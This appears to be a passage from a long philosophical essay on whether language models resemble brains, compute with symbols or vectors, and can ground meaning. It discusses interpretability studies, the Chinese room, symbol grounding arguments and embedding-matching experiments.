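*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to predict brain activity badly while remaining good at predicting words. The researchers compared them with matched models on more than 200 language tasks. For seven of the people whose brain recordings the researchers used, these models did significantly worse. The gap was clearest in grammar and meaning, although the differences within single areas of language were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers conclude that losing the resemblance to brain activity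 substantially impairs a model's handling of language. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but the training may have removed features that any good language system needs, whether or not it works like a brain.

High scores can mislead in studies of vision too. Höfling et al. (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, found that models with equally good scores for one brain region differed sharply in their whole pattern of similarities across regions. They conclude that a good score may be enough to make a model a useful tool, but it does not show that the model computes as the visual cortex does.

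### Chips built to resemble brains

Engineers have continued the work Carver Mead began with his silicon retina. Neuromorphic chips place memory next to the circuits that use it, whereas an ordinary graphics chip keeps moving weights between its memory and processors. Each unit in a neuromorphic chip works only when a spike arrives. Riaz writes in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* that a human brain runs on about as much power as a light bulb, so the hope of saving energy is a large part of the chips' appeal.

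Intel's Loihi chip solved one kind of mathematical problem, whose solution is mostly zeros, up to 100,000 times faster than a conventional processor and with as little as a millionth of the energy. *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (Neuroscience News, 2026) describes a spiking design that classifies emotions from scalp recordings in 18 microseconds with 97.5% less energy than standard models. These figures do not apply to tasks that keep most of the units active.

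Companies now sell such machines. Peddie (2026), in *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*, reports that a Dresden company has built 70,000 SpiNNaker2 chips, each with 152 processor cores, and has installed 12 racks of them. To simulate a human brain using all 10.6 million or so cores, each core would have to simulate about 8,000 neurons. The cores are small conventional processors that carry out stored instructions, so the machine resembles a brain more in how its parts communicate than in what they are. The company markets it as a way to avoid unnecessary computation in AI models.

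Neuromorphic chips have not solved the problem of learning. Some can adjust their connections by local rules, but engineers usually train large spiking networks on graphics chips and then transfer them. Because a spike has no useful slope, they substitute a smooth one during the backward pass. A network trained this way reached 85.65% accuracy on ImageNet, so spiking networks can perform well, but this one still learned through a form of backpropagation.

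Al Mubasher and Awad think backpropagation dominates partly because of hardware. Graphics chips are very good at the large, regular multiplications it needs and poor at scattered local updates. Backpropagation's success is therefore only weak evidence that it is the best way to learn, and no evidence that brains use it.

### Which likeness matters

On Searle's view, none of these comparisons measures whether a network has the powers that produce a mind. He granted in 1990 that connectionist networks can simulate brain processes more accurately than traditional programs, but he took this to support only weak AI. A model that predicts brain scans is useful in the way a weather model is. He also remarked that nobody expects to get wet in a pool of ping-pong balls that model water molecules. The reanalysis of the 2021 recordings gives some independent support to his doubts about such comparisons,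 since a model with no information about any word matched GPT-2 XL's score. Neuromorphic chips add physical events that resemble spikes, but nobody knows whether spiking is among the powers that produce a mind. A low score would not show that a system lacks those powers either, because Searle allows that a very different mechanism might have them.

The Churchlands cared about the style of computation, and expected it to give brainlike machines "vast and decisive advantages" at the tasks animals face. Networks have since far outperformed classical programs at recognising objects and using language, which supports what the Churchlands said about transforming vectors in parallel. This success is weaker evidence for the other features they listed, because language models have almost no recurrent connections, use units much simpler than neurons, and learn by a rule that brains probably don't follow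 exactly. If brains turn out to depend heavily on the timing of spikes or on computation inside dendrites, the Churchlands will have been partly wrong about why these machines succeed.

A functionalist has to say in how much detail two systems must match. The recordings show a modest match between artificial networks and brains if both need only carry some of the same information about words in context. Today's networks are very far from matching brains if the causal role of every neuron matters.

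The prediction studies cannot settle whether there is a match at a level in between, as the two exclusive-or networks show. One has an OR unit and an AND unit. The other has a unit for "only the first input is on" and a unit for "only the second is on". A scanner too coarse to separate the second network's two hidden units would record only their total activity, which always equals OR minus AND. A weighted sum of the first network's units would therefore predict the scan perfectly, even though the two networks compute the answer differently. A scanner that recorded each unit separately would reveal the difference. When only one input is on, the OR and AND units have the same values whichever input it is, so they cannot be used to predict which of the second network's units is active.

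Brain scans combine the activity of many thousands of neurons at each point. Finer recordings would help, but a functionalist like Chalmers also needs to know what would happen if a state were different. McCoy and colleagues can test this in a language model by editing its internal representation so that "clever" describes the lawyer instead of the doctor. The model then behaves as if the sentence it read had called the lawyer clever. The studies that predict brain activity only record that activity without altering it, so they cannot show whether the corresponding change in a person's brain would have the equivalent effect.

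## What transformer language models compute: symbols or vectors

Anyone with a copy of a language model's weights can record or change any number in the model, so researchers can test whether a trained network contains anything like symbols. Fodor, Pylyshyn and Smolensky had to argue about this question largely in the abstract.

### From text to the next word

A transformer takes a text and gives a probability for every possible next word. The transformers that Li and Webb (2026) trained in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* are a convenient example. They have the same dimensions as the smallest GPT-2.

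A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. These are different from Chalmers's computational tokens. Each token has a number in a fixed list, which the model uses to look up a row in a table. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. The model adds a second vector that depends on the token's position, so that word order affects the result.

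The vectors then pass through 12 layers. One part of each layer, called attention, moves information between positions. At every position it multiplies the vector by trained weights to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. If *q* is the query at the current position, and *k*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ are the key and value at position *j*, the current position receives

Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, where *a*ⱼ = e^(*q*·*k*ⱼ ÷ √*d*) ÷ Σₘ e^(*q*·*k*ₘ ÷ √*d*).

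Here *q*·*k*ⱼ means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results, and *d* is the number of entries in each. The sums run over the current position and all earlier ones. Suppose there are three positions and *q*·*k*ⱼ ÷ √*d* comes to 3, 1 and 0. The powers of e are then about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so the weights *a*ⱼ are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The current position receives a mix of the three values, mostly the first. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights and vectors of 64 numbers.

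The other part of the layer works on each position separately. It is a network with 3,072 hidden units, much like the networks of the 1980s. Both parts add their results to the existing vector at each position.

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with the embedding of every token in the list and uses the same exponential formula to turn the resulting scores into probabilities. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

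### Tokens and vectors

Text enters a transformer as discrete tokens and leaves it as discrete tokens, and everything in between is a vector. (A computer stores each number with finitely many digits, so the vectors are continuous only in the sense that a tiny change in a number usually has a tiny effect.)

The token "elephant" looks a lot like the atom ELEPHANT in a LISP program, and its number in the vocabulary list is just as arbitrary. Its embedding is not arbitrary, because training adjusted its 768 numbers together with all the later weights, and a different set of numbers would not work in their place. So the model stops using LISP-like symbols at its first step, and by Chalmers's definition it is subsymbolic.

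Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a neuron in a language model typically performs many seemingly unrelated functions, probably in part because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Single neurons may still be more informative than this suggests. *ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues found that tracing a computation through single neurons takes about as few parts as tracing it through learned combinations of neurons.

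### A transformer programmed by hand

A system that computes with vectors can still carry out a symbolic program. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents a transformer designed to do this, with weights that come from a program rather than from training.

One of its tasks is to continue a pattern of meaningless letters. The network is given an example in which B C V D E becomes D E V B C, and it has to change F G V J K L in the same way. The answer is J K L V F G, because the strings on either side of V swap places, whatever their length.

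The program first divides up the example. V appears in both the example and the new string, so the program treats it as a fixed marker and the strings around it as the values of two variables. It then writes the answer one letter at a time. After J, it finds the earlier J in the new string and copies the letter that followed it, K. The string ends at L, so the program then checks the solved example for what comes next, which is V.

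Each step follows a type of rule familiar from classical AI, which gives an action to take when a condition holds. The network tests the condition by matching a query to a key, and carries out the action with the value vector. An exact rule needs an exact match, so this transformer puts all its attention on one position. An ordinary transformer can come very close to this. If the scores of 3, 1 and 0 grew to 30, 10 and 0, the first position would get all but about two billionths of the weight.

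Smolensky and colleagues also prove that their programming language can express every computable function, so transformers of this kind can in principle compute anything a Turing machine can. The proof assumes unlimited memory, as did the older results about networks with a tape, and it applies to a modified transformer that has attention but no hidden units. They stress that their work is about what transformers can compute, not what transformers can learn. Fodor and Pylyshyn would call this network a mere implementation, and they would be right, since its program completely describes what it does. But because people programmed the network by hand, it cannot show that training produces networks of the same kind.

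### Tensor products in trained models

McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, looked for symbolic structure in networks that had learned from data. They began with small networks trained to manipulate lists of letters, for instance by turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Such a network compresses the list into a vector and then produces its answer from that vector. Their method has three steps:

1. Guess which fillers and roles the vector represents, such as the letters and their places in the list.
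2. Train a separate model to imitate the vector by adding up tensor products of these fillers and roles and applying one fixed linear transformation.
3. Give the imitation to the rest of the original network and check whether the answer is still right.

The imitations gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time in all ten list-reversing networks when places were counted from both ends of the list. They failed when every letter had the same role, as one would expect. They also did worse when a letter's place was identified by its two neighbours, much as the past-tense model did with sounds, even though this scheme allows 729 roles and the better one only 21. So the method cannot find just any structure a researcher looks for.

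They then studied seven large language models. In all of them, the vector for the full stop after a simple sentence such as "The spy helped the poet" contained enough information to reconstruct the sentence perfectly, and a tensor-product imitation of the vector worked just as well. They tested one of the seven, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. When they replaced the vectors for each problem with imitations at every layer, using roles suited to the task, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its accuracy with the original vectors.

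They could also edit part of a structure. Given −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS should answer −14. Subtracting the pattern for 3 in its position and adding the pattern for 8 should change the answer to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time, and the average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

Another of their experiments bears on systematicity. They trained the imitating model on lists that never had, say, C in third place, and then tested it on lists that did. If the original network stored "C in third place" as a single unit, unrelated to C in other places, the imitating model could not work out its vector. With three such letters in a list, it could only assign them to places at random, and would be right one time in six. It did much better than that for almost every network, so those networks must combine letters and places in a regular way. But the original networks' training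 had included these combinations, so the result shows how they represent familiar combinations, not whether they can handle new ones.

### Tracing single computations

Tensor products describe how a network stores a structure, but not how the network computes with it. Lindsey and colleagues traced particular computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model that replaced its neurons with 30 million features, many of them easy to interpret. They used the copy to work out how the model might produce an answer, then tested that explanation by changing the same features in the real model.

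When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Texas become active and lead to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed these features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore goes through an intermediate step, although a direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributes to the answer.

The model adds 36 and 59 by two routes in parallel. One estimates the total at about 92, and the other uses a memorised table of digits, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. When the model was asked how it got this answer, its output described the school method of carrying the one. That method correctly predicts the model's answer but does not describe how the model computed it.

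The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. One example is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The volumes count from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year became 1998. A part that does the same job in such different contexts has something in common with a classical symbol. (These are successful cases, and the method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts that the researchers tried.)

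Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, investigated how language models keep track of who loves what. A classical program might store the pair "Tim, tea" and look it up when needed. To find out what a language model does, they gave it a text in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asked what Tim loves. Just before the answer, they replaced the model's internal state with one from a different text. In that text Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The answer then depends on what information the transplanted state carries:

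| Information in the transplanted state | Answer |
|---|---|
| The answer is in the second pair | Jam |
| The question is about Ann | Ale |
| The answer is "pie" | Pie |

All three kinds of information mattered in each of the nine models tested. In a list of 20 groups, position largely determined the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and its influence spread to neighbouring groups. A formula combining the three mechanisms agreed 95% with the models' predictions. This is very different from classical lookup, which either finds the right pair or doesn't.

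### How training produces symbols

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues found attention heads that process abstract patterns in three stages. Some convert words into variables, others predict the next variable, and others convert that variable back into a word.

To find out what makes such mechanisms develop, Li and Webb trained networks from scratch on two patterns, ABA and ABB. For example, "rug fig rug pen cup" should continue with "pen", and "rug fig fig pen cup" with "cup". To test for an abstract variable, they took the average difference between ABA and ABB vectors at the third word and added it to the network's vector there, without changing any of the words. They then counted how often the network produced the other pattern's answer.

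The result depended on how varied the training examples were. Once the networks had learned the task, the edit never worked in those trained with 50 different words and almost always worked in those trained with 500 or more. With 100 words, it worked 5% of the time after training on two patterns and 95% of the time after training on ten. The network's design mattered much less: with a large vocabulary, the edit worked 100% of the time even in a plain network without attention.

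In another version, half of the words appeared only in role A during training and the other half only in role B. Networks with a small vocabulary failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. They were rather like a speaker who understands "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought we never meet such a speaker. Networks with a large vocabulary passed the same test, although those words had never appeared in those roles during training.

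Chalmers's 1993 defence of networks did not explain how they become systematic. Li and Webb partly explain this for small networks and very simple patterns. Their networks developed only the heads that convert words into variables, and applied the patterns in another way. The training examples, however, came from a program that followed the patterns perfectly. Language models likewise learn from text by people who are already systematic, and they receive far more language than any child hears. A complete account of how models become systematic might therefore still not explain how people do.

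### Wording, shortcuts and the systematicity challenge

If a model worked only on a problem's structure, the wording would not matter once the model had extracted that structure. Tests of recent models give mixed results. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge whether 1,000 work tasks were exposed to automation. Rewording the instructions without changing the rules left between 84% and 89% of the judgments the same. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions and found no statistically reliable change in four models' choices.

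*AlienBench* (2026), which scores how novel a model's imaginary creatures are, found larger differences. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2.13 with one wording of the request and 5.07 with another. But the second wording stated that the creature had "evolved", which changes the content slightly, and each average comes from only ten answers. *The Wording Effect* (2026) proposes a cleaner test that uses only rewordings with the same meaning, and reports a model's best and worst accuracy across them.

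A language model's sensitivity to wording is weak evidence that it doesn't compute with symbols. People are sensitive to wording too, and a classical program can parse an unusual sentence incorrectly before it starts to reason.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue more directly in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They examine a small transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented in 2023 as an answer to the challenge. It interprets tiny invented languages from a few examples. Some words in these languages name coloured discs, and others are instructions such as "repeat three times". They tested the network on 100 new expressions, changing which word stood for which colour. The network interpreted 51 correctly under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 under none.

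The network was trained only on instructions that produced between two and eight discs, and it couldn't learn to repeat something nine times, or even once. More variety did not always help, and making all the lengths equally common in training made the network generalise worse. Today's language models are much larger and have far more varied training, so they may not share these failures.

Their other objection would apply even to a network that never made a mistake. If a language had just four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*, a network could store them as a list and be perfectly systematic. But the list would not explain why everyone who speaks the language knows all four sentences and nobody knows only three. Fodor and McLaughlin had made the same objection to Smolensky's networks.

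The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that classical systems need not be systematic either, as *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. Goodale and Mascarenhas agree but reply that an unsystematic classical system needs more complicated rules. A rule that lets any name go in any position is simpler than one that makes an exception for *bRa*, so a symbolic system is systematic by default.

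A network's default method depends on its training. Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies found a statistical shortcut first and developed the abstract variables only after much longer training. Networks with large vocabularies had developed the variables by the time they mastered the task. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted the architecture itself to guarantee systematicity, and these results don't show that it does. But the results also count against their suggestion that systematicity in a network could only be an accident of its wiring.

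### Implementation or approximation

McCoy and colleagues think their results support Smolensky's 1988 claim that symbols describe a network only approximately. One of their reasons is that the edits to GPT-OSS worked 90.3% of the time, whereas a true symbol system should respond correctly to every edit. This is not very strong evidence, because the researchers had to guess the fillers and roles, and a slightly wrong guess could make an edit fail even in a perfect symbol system.

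Their better evidence comes from the vectors for full stops, from which they trained a decoder to reconstruct complicated sentences. The decoder got 71% of the sentences exactly right from vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, and 96% from tensor-product imitations of them, which it had never seen during training. It must have learned to rely on a symbolic structure that is only roughly present in the model's own vectors.

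Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that a rough implementation is still an implementation. The voltages in a computer chip are never exact, but we still say the chip runs its program. This is a good reply if the inexactness doesn't affect what the model does. It had little effect on the six tasks, where GPT-OSS did almost as well with exact tensor products as with its own vectors. But McCoy and colleagues chose those tasks because they suit symbols. Smolensky expected symbols to work less well for intuitive thought, where the pattern representing coffee changes with its container.

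The traced computations look more like what Smolensky described. One adds by combining a rough total with a table of digits instead of following the usual rule for addition. Another uses a pointer that becomes vague in the middle of a list, which a classical pointer would not do. A classical theorist could write a program that imitates these mechanisms, but its steps would involve degrees of activity and weighted combinations, which Smolensky said a precise description would need.

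To settle the matter, researchers could extend the replacement experiment to everything people use a language model for, including telling jokes and interpreting vague remarks. They would also need a symbolic program that predicts what the model does with the replaced vectors, including its mistakes. If both worked, the original numbers would only be the hardware on which a symbolic program runs, and Smolensky would have to admit the "genuine defeat" he described in 1988. If the model could still do logic but could no longer interpret vague remarks, he would be right that symbols are only an approximation. The method used on GPT-OSS cannot yet support such a test because researchers must specify the fillers and roles in advance, and nobody knows what those would be for a joke.

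## The two rooms applied to language models

Searle's man can run a transformer without knowing whether it contains symbols. He needs a list of its weights, instructions for attention and the other steps, and a great deal of paper. Suppose the model has 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. When somebody hands him a question in Chinese, he looks up the row of numbers for each token, then multiplies and adds his way through the layers. Almost every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so each token costs him about 14 billion steps. At one step per second, that is

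14 × 10⁹ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷ seconds in a year) ≈ 440 years.

He ends up with a probability for every token in the list, rolls dice to pick one, writes it down and starts on the next. A question of 20 tokens and an answer of 100 would take him about 53,000 years, which is some 2,000 times faster than Bourbaki's estimate for a hard question. But many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and 10,000 tokens would take him 4.4 million years.

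### A rule book that nobody wrote

In Searle's original room, the English rules refer to particular Chinese signs, and whoever wrote them presumably knew Chinese. The instructions for running a transformer would fit in a pamphlet and refer to no signs. Everything specific to Chinese is in the model's 7 billion weights, which would fill 28,000 volumes of 500 pages, at 500 weights to a page. Given a different set of volumes, the man could follow the same pamphlet to answer in Finnish or write computer code.

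A training procedure, not a Chinese speaker, set the model's weights by adjusting them until the model predicted Chinese text well. The man could carry out that procedure too. Training takes roughly six steps per weight per token, so training on 2 trillion tokens of text would take him 2.7 × 10¹⁵ years, nearly 200,000 times the age of the universe.

None of this affects Searle's argument, which applies to any program at any speed. The man still gives fluent answers without knowing Chinese. Learned weights rule out one simple explanation of the fluency, that programmers put their own understanding of Chinese into the rules. But the training text came from people who understood Chinese, so Searle could say that the fluency comes from their understanding instead.

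Applying the room to a language model weakens the intuition that the man inside understands nothing. Readers easily feel that matching squiggles with squoggles doesn't amount to understanding because they can picture everything the man does. But nobody can picture 53,000 years of multiplication, or tell what the volumes contain by leafing through them.

*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) repeats the familiar objection that the whole system might understand even if the man doesn't, but it keeps Searle's argument as a challenge to explain how a system could understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not. Anyone who thinks that language models understand still has to give that explanation.

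### The three axioms again

Axiom 1, that programs are purely formal, seems as well supported for a transformer as for a LISP program. The man's arithmetic does not depend on what anything means, and any machine could do it. Keshet (2026) adds in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that training rewards a model for predicting the next token, not for grasping meaning or truth.

The best objection is that the weights carry information about the world, in roughly the way that tree rings carry information about past rainfall. The vectors for "Paris" and "France" are related as they are because people wrote about Paris, and what they wrote depended on where Paris is.

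But this defence requires giving up strong AI as Searle defined it. If a random number generator happened to produce the same 7 billion weights, the resulting model would run the same program and give the same answers, with no link to Paris. If the link is what gives the real model's states their meaning, the random model's states have none, and running the program is not enough for meaning, which is Searle's conclusion 1. Somebody who appeals to the history of language models can still hold that actual models mean what they write, and many defenders would probably accept that position.

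Keshet supports axiom 2, that minds have contents, by contrasting a person with a thermometer. A person who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has a thought that means something to them, and they are mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C when the room is colder is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. He argues correctly that the randomness in picking tokens does not amount to choosing what to write. But this matters little, because the same model with the same weights can run without randomness by always taking the most probable token.

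Paul Churchland's later work suggests a different account of what contents are. Matthew Brown, a philosopher and former doctoral student of Churchland's, applies that work to language models in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026). Churchland thought of a trained network's possible states as a high-dimensional map on which similar things lie close together. A concept is a region that the network's activity tends to settle into, and reasoning is the transformation of one vector into another. Brown thinks that on this theory a capable language model knows and understands things. But its map is of language, so it knows the world only at second hand, through a medium that Churchland often criticised.

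On Churchland's theory, Keshet's dog-watcher and a language model differ in degree. The theory still has to explain why a map is of one thing and not another. A map of Corsica would not become a map of an undiscovered island that happened to have the same coastline. So the argument returns to axiom 3, and to whether the relations inside a text, or inside a model trained on text, can be enough for meaning.

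### Text without the world

The best-known argument that language models can't learn meaning from text alone comes from a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the speakers. It manages small talk well enough. Then the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. They define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. The octopus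 cannot learn that relation because it has access only to the words.

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar message about a bear and got nothing useful back. Today's models respond with sensible advice, so the failure that was supposed to reveal the missing meaning no longer occurs. The comparison is slightly unfair, however, because the octopus had overheard only two people, while a language model's training text contains many encounters with bears.

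Bender later proposed a thought experiment that does not depend on any failure. You are alone in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time, but somebody has removed every book that contains pictures or a language other than Thai. It seems you could learn which strings of letters go together without ever learning what any of them means. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, treats both stories as reformulations of the Chinese room. Both also resemble Harnad's Chinese–Chinese dictionary, but with far more text.

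In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, a 2026 exchange with ChatGPT and Claude, Harnad writes that language models "cheat, with the crib notes" from their enormous training text. The people who wrote that text had seen and handled the things they wrote about, so their words were grounded, and the models make use of those words. He thinks the most likely explanation of the models' success is a structure in language that shows up at a very large scale, the idea behind the title of his *Language Writ Large* (2024).

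People also learn some words only from descriptions, and hardly anyone who uses the word "quark" has detected one. Harnad would answer that these words rest on others the person learned directly, as "zebra" can rest on "horse" and "stripes", and that a model trained only on text has learned no words directly. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes asking university students what "red" means. They suggest wavelengths or the cells of the eye, but a child who knows nothing about either can still pick out red things. A model could learn from text that blood is red and that red is closer to orange than to green, yet be unable to pick out red things.

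Many current systems can do that, because they also process images. Keshet replies that their grounding is limited, since they often describe things that are not in the picture, apparently because the text influences them more than the image does. These errors show that the link to the picture is unreliable, not that it is absent. People also misread signs when they expect a different word.

Other systems can also act, by using tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that calls tools for the model and returns the results. If such a model writes a faulty program, it then receives an error message that no human wrote. So the arguments about text alone apply to fewer and fewer systems in use, but Searle's argument applies to all of them, because the man in the room could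 process the numbers from a camera or an error message without knowing what they were.

### Meaning from relations among words

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) traces the opposite view to a 1954 linguistic hypothesis that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. A transformer goes further by giving a word a different vector in each context, so "play" has one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play".

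Harnad's site also carries the abstract of a February 2026 talk by the psychologist Gary Lupyan, who replaced most or all of the content words in a text with nonsense and asked language models to make sense of it. One model recovered "He dragged a spare chair" from "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". The nonsense sentence alone would fit "He opened a blue door" equally well, so the model must have used clues from elsewhere in the text. Lupyan concludes that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it.

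His example supports McCarthy's point that a long text leaves few sensible readings. It also has the same limit as McCarthy's ciphers, because the model had two kinds of help that somebody in the Thai library lacks. The little words were still English, and the model had already learned from other texts what people tend to drag and which things tend to be spare.

Gvoždiak reports Reto Gubelmann's reply to the grounding problem. Gubelmann argues that words get their meaning from a community's norms for using them, not from links to things, and that these norms leave traces in text that a model can learn. This works best for words like "therefore" or "promise", which don't name anything one could point to. It works less well for "red", because part of using "red" correctly is applying it to red things, and text contains only reports of people doing so. Conforming to a norm also differs from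 being answerable to it. Keshet thinks that something is answerable for its statements only if it can take them as its own commitments, and that no current model can.

### How a model's states could refer

Philosophers often explain reference by causal history. A speaker today can refer to Aristotle because earlier speakers passed the name down from people who knew him. A language model is trained on text that belongs to the same chain, so perhaps its states inherit the reference. But a parrot that picks up the name is also at the end of a causal chain, and most people would say it does not refer to Aristotle.

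The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who named the vector grounding problem, add a further condition. A state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and if learning or selection has given it the function of doing so. Predicting text may not give a model's states that function, because the model only has to get the text right. But developers usually train models further on human judgments of their answers, and people tend to prefer true answers. Mollo and Millière argue that this can give some states the function of tracking how the world is. They think a body and cameras are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

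Schüle doubts that this later training matters much, since earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities without it. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Schüle is discussing what information the internal vectors contain, while Mollo and Millière are discussing what the vectors are for. Training could change what the vectors are for without much changing the information they contain.

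Their account has the same difficulty as a network whose trainer labels the statues, because the standard of correctness comes from the people who judge the answers. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) tries to avoid relying on such judges. It compares agents that use signals whose meanings an experimenter assigned with agents that develop their own signals while working on a shared task. The paper likens the first kind to the Chinese room. It suggests that the second kind's signals are about features of the task for the agents themselves, since they lose reward when they misunderstand each other. But the experimenter decided what would earn a reward, and it is hard to see why losing one should matter to the agents.

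Chalmers rejects the assumption that thought needs contact of this kind. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, his 2023 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he argued that a being with no senses could still think, for example about mathematics. If he is right, a model's lack of senses does not rule out thought or understanding, but whether it has either remains an open question. This fits his earlier reply to Harnad's dictionary. He treats consciousness as a separate question. He put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at under 10%, and the chance of conscious successors within a decade at 25% or more. One obstacle he listed was the models' lack of internal feedback, which is also their clearest difference from brains.

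### Matching codes without a dictionary

McCarthy had only cipher arithmetic to support his claim that structure limits interpretation. Researchers have since tested related claims on the vectors inside trained models.

An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector. Two models trained separately give the same text vectors that have nothing obvious in common. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, took a million vectors from one model and a million from another, made from different texts, and trained a network to translate between them without a single matching pair. The network had to meet four conditions:

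- Another network, trained to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, should fail to do so.
- Translating a vector there and back should return the original.
- Encoding a vector and then decoding it for the same model, without translating it, should also return the original.
- Texts with similar vectors before translation should have similar vectors afterwards.

They then translated the vectors of 8,192 new texts and counted a translation as correct if the nearest genuine vector belonged to the same text. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried something closer to linking words with the world. For each of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and aeroplanes, they averaged a vision model's vectors for pictures and, separately, a language model's vectors for descriptions. A computer then searched all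 3,628,800 ways of pairing the two sets of averages for the one that best preserved the distances within each set.

| What the researchers matched | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Text vectors from different families of model, general questions and answers | 82–100% | 0.01% |
| The same families, medical records | 1–60% | 0.01% |
| Text vectors into those of CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 0–35% | 0.01% |
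| Ten kinds of picture with ten descriptions, for the best vision model | 80–100% | 10% |

The amount of data matters in a way that recalls the unicity distance of a cipher. For one pair of models, Jha and colleagues got 1% of translations right when they had only 10,000 vectors from one of the models, but 81% with 50,000. (The failure with less data might be due to the method, and not to rival solutions that fitted equally well.)

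Distances can sometimes reveal which picture goes with which word. Cats and dogs are close together and aeroplanes are far from both, so the odd one out must be the aeroplane. Telling the cat from the dog then depends on whether the same one is slightly nearer to the aeroplane in both models. If neither is nearer, swapping them leaves the distances unchanged, and no amount of computing can tell them apart. Schnaus and colleagues name this kind of symmetry as a limit of blind matching, along with concepts such as freedom of speech that hardly appear in pictures.

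Accuracy also dropped as the researchers added more kinds of thing. They could match some sets of up to about 40 kinds well, but they had used the correct pairing to find those sets. The result shows that such sets exist, but it doesn't show that someone could find them without already knowing the correct pairing.

A broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024, is that models of all kinds are converging on a shared representation of reality as they grow. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the evidence came from the way researchers measured similarity. Longer vectors look more alike by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and two 48-layer models have 2,304 pairs to choose from, compared with 144 for two 12-layer models. When Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items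 to measure how much similarity remained without any real correspondence, and corrected for it, the overall convergence largely disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours across models, but the distances between them did not match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates relations from distances at both small and large scales, and likewise finds more agreement on relations. A list of neighbours leaves more interpretations open than a full set of distances would.

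Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove in *Platonic Reasoning*, the newest paper, that a text model can match an image model only to the extent that the image model's states can be predicted from the texts. If captions mention the shape of each object but never its colour, no number of captions will let the model recover the colours. Bender and Koller are right about such information, but text does capture a great deal. A model with 109 million weights, trained only on Wikipedia, matched the image model DINOv2 better than language models with up to 284 billion weights did.

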